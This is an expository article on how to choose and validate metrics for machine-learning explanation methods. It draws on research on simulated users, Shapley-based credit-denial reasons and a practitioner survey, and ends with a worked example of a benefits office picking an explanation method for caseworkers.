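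Finally, researchers who validate a metric should report whether anyone optimised it, and how. The most obvious way is to train a model directly on the score, but trying 164 settings and keeping the best is also optimisation. A research field also optimises a metric when it publishes new methods because they beat the old ones on it. A researcher who never trained on the metric may therefore still be using a method that was selected for its score. In that case, results from human studies done before the metric became popular are weak evidence that it is valid for the new method, and the researcher needs to test a sample of that method's explanations with people.

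## How should a metric be chosen for a given use?

A developer who wants to score an explanation has many metrics to choose from. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that lists more than 100, including over 23 for robustness, which means giving similar explanations for similar inputs. Researchers have suggested three ways to choose. A developer could look for patterns in how well people do with many explanation methods on many tasks, work out the metric from the purpose of the explanation, or test whether a candidate metric predicts how well people do one particular task.

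### A table of tasks and methods

To find patterns across tasks, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested applying matrix factorization to their imagined table of real tasks and methods. Online shops use this technique to predict what a customer will like from the choices of similar customers. In this invented version of the table, each entry is the number of percentage points by which the method raises the share of correct decisions:

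| Task | Top three features for the case | Short rule list | Graph of every feature's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor checks one diagnosis | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| A moderator reviews one post | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| An auditor looks for bias in a lending model | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| A loan officer reviews an unusual application | 4 | 5 | ? |

Factorization gives each task and each method a few hidden numbers, chosen so that

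gain ≈ a₁ × b₁ + a₂ × b₂

where the a's belong to the task and the b's to the method. Two numbers each are enough for this table. The methods get (4, 0), (3, 2) and (1, 5), the doctor's task gets (2, 0), the moderator's gets (1, 0) and the auditor's gets (0, 2). The loan officer's two known results fit only (1, 1), which predicts a gain of 6 points from the graphs.

The first hidden number might represent how quickly someone can apply the method to a single case, and the second how much of the model it covers. But the calculation produces numbers without labels, and many other sets of numbers would reproduce the table equally well, so researchers would have to guess what the numbers mean and then test the guess. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested that the relevant factors might include the time available, the user's expertise, and whether the user needs to understand one decision or the whole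 model. They hoped to test these with cheaper experiments on simulated tasks.

The table comparing methods could also help someone choose a metric. Suppose the three methods show 3, 6 and 20 features. The doctor gains most from the method that shows 3, and the auditor gains most from the one that shows 20. A metric that scores fewer features as better would therefore be a good proxy for the doctor's task, but would lead the auditor to choose the worst method.

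Nearly ten years later, little of the table has been built. Jabbour and colleagues needed 457 clinicians to test one kind of explanation on one task, and a table of ten tasks and ten methods has 100 cells. Each new method also adds a column, and the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed mentioned 40 methods. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted public collections of tasks, like the collections of datasets that researchers already share. Unlike reusing a dataset, though, testing a new explanation method takes more hours from doctors or lawyers.

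### Filling the table more cheaply

One shortcut for choosing a metric is to ask people what they would need from an explanation. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, had 35 experts on explanations and 32 online workers rate the importance of 12 properties for up to six purposes, on a scale from 1 to 5. Completeness, meaning that the explanation covers everything the model uses, averaged 4.28 for auditing a model but 3.45 for assessing what it can do. Compactness averaged 2.84 for auditing and 3.58 for assessing.

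The experts' ratings differed by purpose but not significantly between lending, hiring, medicine and two other applications. If this holds up, the table could be much smaller, with a row for each purpose instead of one for each task in each industry. However, each expert considered only one application, so there were about seven experts for each. The ratings also record what people think would help them, and people in Baer and colleagues' heatmap experiment were poor judges of how well they understood the model.

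Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, replace the participants with a trained program. For each explanation method, they do the following:

1. They collect examples of what a participant would see, such as a loan application and its explanation, together with the right answer to the participant's question.
2. They train a machine-learning model to give the right answer from this information.
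3. They measure its accuracy on new examples.

Chen and colleagues tried the program on forward simulation, on predicting whether raising one feature would raise the output, and on detecting whether a model's training data contained a systematic error. When the program did significantly better with one explanation than another, they found a similar gap among people. A low score is a good reason to drop a method before paying for a human study, because the explanation probably lacks the necessary information. A high score is weaker evidence that the method will help people, since they may miss information that a program can find. Chen and colleagues therefore use the program to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace human studies.

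Nofshin and colleagues, whose team included Doshi-Velez, tested properties instead of named methods. They built explanations to be as faithful as possible, either without any other requirement or while also being sparse, robust or both. Their simulated user was a decision tree with at most two levels, which they gave rounded numbers because people may shorten long ones. To imitate limited attention, they made a second version that used only the two largest attributions when working out the model's output. The simulated user did best with different explanations on different tasks:

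| Task | Explanations that worked best for the simulated user |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the model used a forbidden feature | Faithful, with no other requirement |
| Predict whether changing a feature would raise the output | Robust |
| Predict the output | Faithful or sparse |
| Predict the output, with limited attention | Sparse |

The result for robust explanations came from a function with a steady overall trend and many small wiggles. A faithful explanation of one case describes the nearest wiggle, which may slope downward when the trend is upward. Someone who is asked about the effect of a larger change does better with an explanation that ignores the wiggle. A developer who chose explanations only for their faithfulness near the case would pick the wrong one for this task.

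They then tested these predictions on 156 people, who diagnosed imaginary aliens. The simulation had predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations, and seven appeared among the participants as a whole. All three predictions about forbidden features held, but none of the five about people working under time pressure did. Nofshin and colleagues describe the simulation as accurate, partly because 13 of the 17 differences appeared among the better-performing half of each group. This second result is weaker evidence, because a typical group had only ten people, and selecting the five with the best scores makes each group look more consistent than it was. More encouragingly, people never did better with the explanation that the simulation had predicted would be worse. The method may therefore be useful for ruling out poor explanations, but it can't yet fill the table without tests on people.

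### Starting from the purpose

Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, discuss the same hidden factors but would ask the user about them instead of inferring them from data. The user and developer agree on what kind of explanation the user wants, and the developer then designs a method that provides it or shows that no method can. For example, a chemist who wants to know why a network classified a molecule as it did might ask which part of the molecule was responsible. Naik and Turán think this works best in science, medicine and forensics, where users already have a rough idea of what counts as an explanation.

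American lending law partly specifies what an explanation must contain. A lender that refuses someone credit must send a notice stating the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation of the rules, these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and the notice may not leave out any principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and may choose how it selects the reasons.

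Shanklin and colleagues examine the procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for choosing these reasons. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant. To score a factor, it switches the factors one at a time from the reference values to the applicant's and records how much switching that factor changes the predicted risk. The average change over every possible order is the factor's Shapley contribution. The notice lists the factors with the largest contributions.

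The procedure implies a metric by which a notice is better if the factors it names have larger average contributions. Shanklin and colleagues ask whether the law and its purposes justify two choices in this metric.

One is the reference applicant, with whom the refused applicant is compared. A notice explains why the bank refused someone instead of approving them, and is supposed to help them see where they fell short. Shanklin and colleagues argue that both points favour a reference applicant who only just qualified. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but its published example uses a stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. Suppose people who only just qualify have about five years of credit history, and the stronger reference applicant has 15 years. An applicant with eight years could then receive a notice that lists their credit history as a reason for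 refusal, even though people with shorter histories were approved.

The official interpretation only partly supports this argument. One of its two examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average of all applicants. The near-miss reference therefore fits the law's purpose better, but the rules don't require it.

The other choice is how to divide the effect of factors that act together. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

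| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But if the record of heavy credit use was a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would do more than correcting either listed factor. This counts against using Shapley contributions if the notice is meant to help people find errors.

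Ranking factors by the right-hand column has problems too. The top two would be credit history and credit use, but correcting both lowers the score by only 4, while correcting late payments and inquiries lowers it by 5.5. The best pair to correct is late payments and either credit history or credit use, which lowers the score by 7. If the penalty of 4 instead applied when *either* credit history or credit use was bad, correcting only one would change nothing, so both would have a zero in the right-hand column.

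The right ranking depends on whether we expect the applicant to correct one mistake, improve several things or learn what counted most. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law and its purposes don't settle this question, and that a bank using Shapley contributions needs to defend the choice. They leave the rest of the metric for future work.

Their analysis helps establish construct validity, which is how well a measurement captures the concept it is said to measure. If "principal reason" means a factor whose correction would help, then a metric that ranks the most helpful corrections last has poor construct validity, however precisely the lender computes it. The lender can discover this from a small example without recruiting anyone, but the example can't show whether applicants understand the notice or go on to find errors in their records.

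### Testing a metric on one task

Moshkovitz and colleagues address that gap by proposing to test properties such as sparsity with people, one task at a time, an approach they call task-grounded objective evaluation. The bank could give applicants notices selected in different ways, record how many planted errors they find, and check whether applicants find the most errors with the notices that score best on its metric. This amounts to filling in one row of Doshi-Velez and Kim's table and looking for a score that ranks the methods in the same order. It requires much less testing than filling in the whole table, but the result applies only to that task.

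The human task has to resemble the real one. Liao and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Buçinca and others, which found that tasks such as forward simulation poorly predicted success on real decisions. Their example is someone who needs to know when not to trust a model. Forward simulation doesn't test this, because a person can predict a model's output without knowing whether it is likely to be wrong. Liao and colleagues suggest asking people directly whether a prediction is uncertain, or computing how closely the uncertainty expressed in the explanation matches the model's real uncertainty.

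Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey asked people about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Respondents could give more than one answer:

| How they checked their explanations, or what they found difficult | Share |
|---|---|
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks | 38.2% |
| Used quantitative metrics | 35.3% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
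| Did not check faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1% |

The most common check, comparison with expert knowledge, tests plausibility, not faithfulness. The choice of method was also fairly informal, with 52.9% citing ease of implementation or good documentation and 29.4% citing support from rigorous research.

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that practitioners ignore existing metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter for their work. The survey gives only limited support for this. Practitioners might also avoid metrics because they haven't heard of them or because their software doesn't include them. "Ignore" is also too strong, since about three times as many respondents used metrics as ran user studies.

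The sample is also small, so even if the 34 people had been chosen at random, the true share using metrics could be anywhere from about 21% to 52%. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, and about three quarters of respondents called them moderately or significantly helpful. They also cite earlier evidence that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. The survey is better evidence that some experienced users don't know how to check an explanation than of how common the problem is.

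### Reporting several metrics side by side

If nobody knows which metric is right, it seems safer to report several, because a single score can hide a serious weakness and readers with different purposes may need different scores. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) sorts almost all computed properties into four families: robustness, faithfulness, compactness and consistency across groups of people. Reporting one score from each family gives a fuller picture than reporting four versions of faithfulness.

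A list of scores identifies the best method only if one method scores best on every property. Often no method can, because improving one property can make another worse. A short explanation of a complicated model has to leave something out, and an explanation that stays the same for similar inputs can't follow every small change in the model. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation method should balance such properties to suit the task.

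Averaging the scores hides this choice. Suppose method A scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.5 for simplicity, while method B scores 0.7 and 0.8. With equal weights, B wins, 0.75 to 0.70. If faithfulness counts double, A wins, about 0.77 to 0.73. Someone still has to decide how much faithfulness matters, which is the same problem as choosing a metric. Fitting the weights to human results is better in principle, but Liedeker and colleagues' combinations of metrics predicted people's ratings poorly.

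Reporting more metrics also gives a new method more chances to look good. If two methods are equally good and five unrelated metrics each favour one of them at random, the new method has a 97% chance of winning on at least one. A researcher who then emphasises that metric can report an improvement that doesn't exist. Medical researchers address a similar problem by naming a trial's main outcome in advance. Researchers who study explanations could likewise name one metric in advance, say why it suits the task, and report the others as checks for side effects.

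### A worked choice

Suppose a city's benefits office uses a model to flag claims for possible fraud. Some flags result from data-entry errors, such as an income typed with an extra zero. For each flag, caseworkers see a list of the three entries that an explanation method ranks highest. The office is choosing which method to use, and it wants to know whether caseworkers catch more of these errors with the list than without it.

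The office needs a metric that reflects this claim. It takes claims that the model did not flag and changes one entry in each so that the model flags them. It then calculates

hit rate = planted errors that appear in the list ÷ all planted errors

Restoring the changed entry removes the flag, so the office knows that the entry mattered. A caseworker is usually looking for one wrong entry, so the metric shouldn't penalise a method for naming an entry that matters only in combination with another. Comprehensiveness would suit this purpose less well. Removing three other entries together might lower the fraud score more, and a list of those three would then score higher even though it omits the error.

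To validate the hit rate, the office recruits 200 caseworkers and divides them at random into five groups. One group sees no list. The others see lists from four different methods, all in the same layout. Each person reviews 40 flags, half of them with a planted error. Suppose these are the results, and that the differences in errors caught between hit rates of 50%, 70% and 90% are larger than chance would explain:

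| List | Hit rate | Errors caught | Sound flags wrongly dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% | 10% |
| Method A | 50% | 48% | 11% |
| Method B | 70% | 55% | 10% |
| Method C | 70% | 56% | 11% |
| Method D | 90% | 63% | 11% |

As the hit rate rises, caseworkers catch more errors but don't dismiss noticeably more sound flags. Methods B and C have the same hit rate and help caseworkers about equally, so knowing which one produced the list adds little to the prediction.

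The office could then choose method D and use the hit rate to screen later methods. It could expect a method with a hit rate of 80% to help caseworkers catch about 59% of errors, if the lists still have three entries and the errors and caseworkers are similar to those in the study. The result wouldn't justify a switch to lists of ten entries, which would contain the error more often but also give caseworkers more to check. The result also wouldn't justify saying that caseworkers understand the model or can tell whether it treats a group unfairly, because the study tested neither.

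If all four groups had caught about 48% of the errors, the office would have no reason to choose between methods by hit rate, even if the metric seemed sensible. The office might do better to change the layout or give caseworkers more time. If a developer later trains a method to raise the hit rate, the office should test some of that method's lists on caseworkers again. The method could learn to pick out entries that look mistyped, whether or not the model relied on them, and caseworkers may already catch most of those without help.
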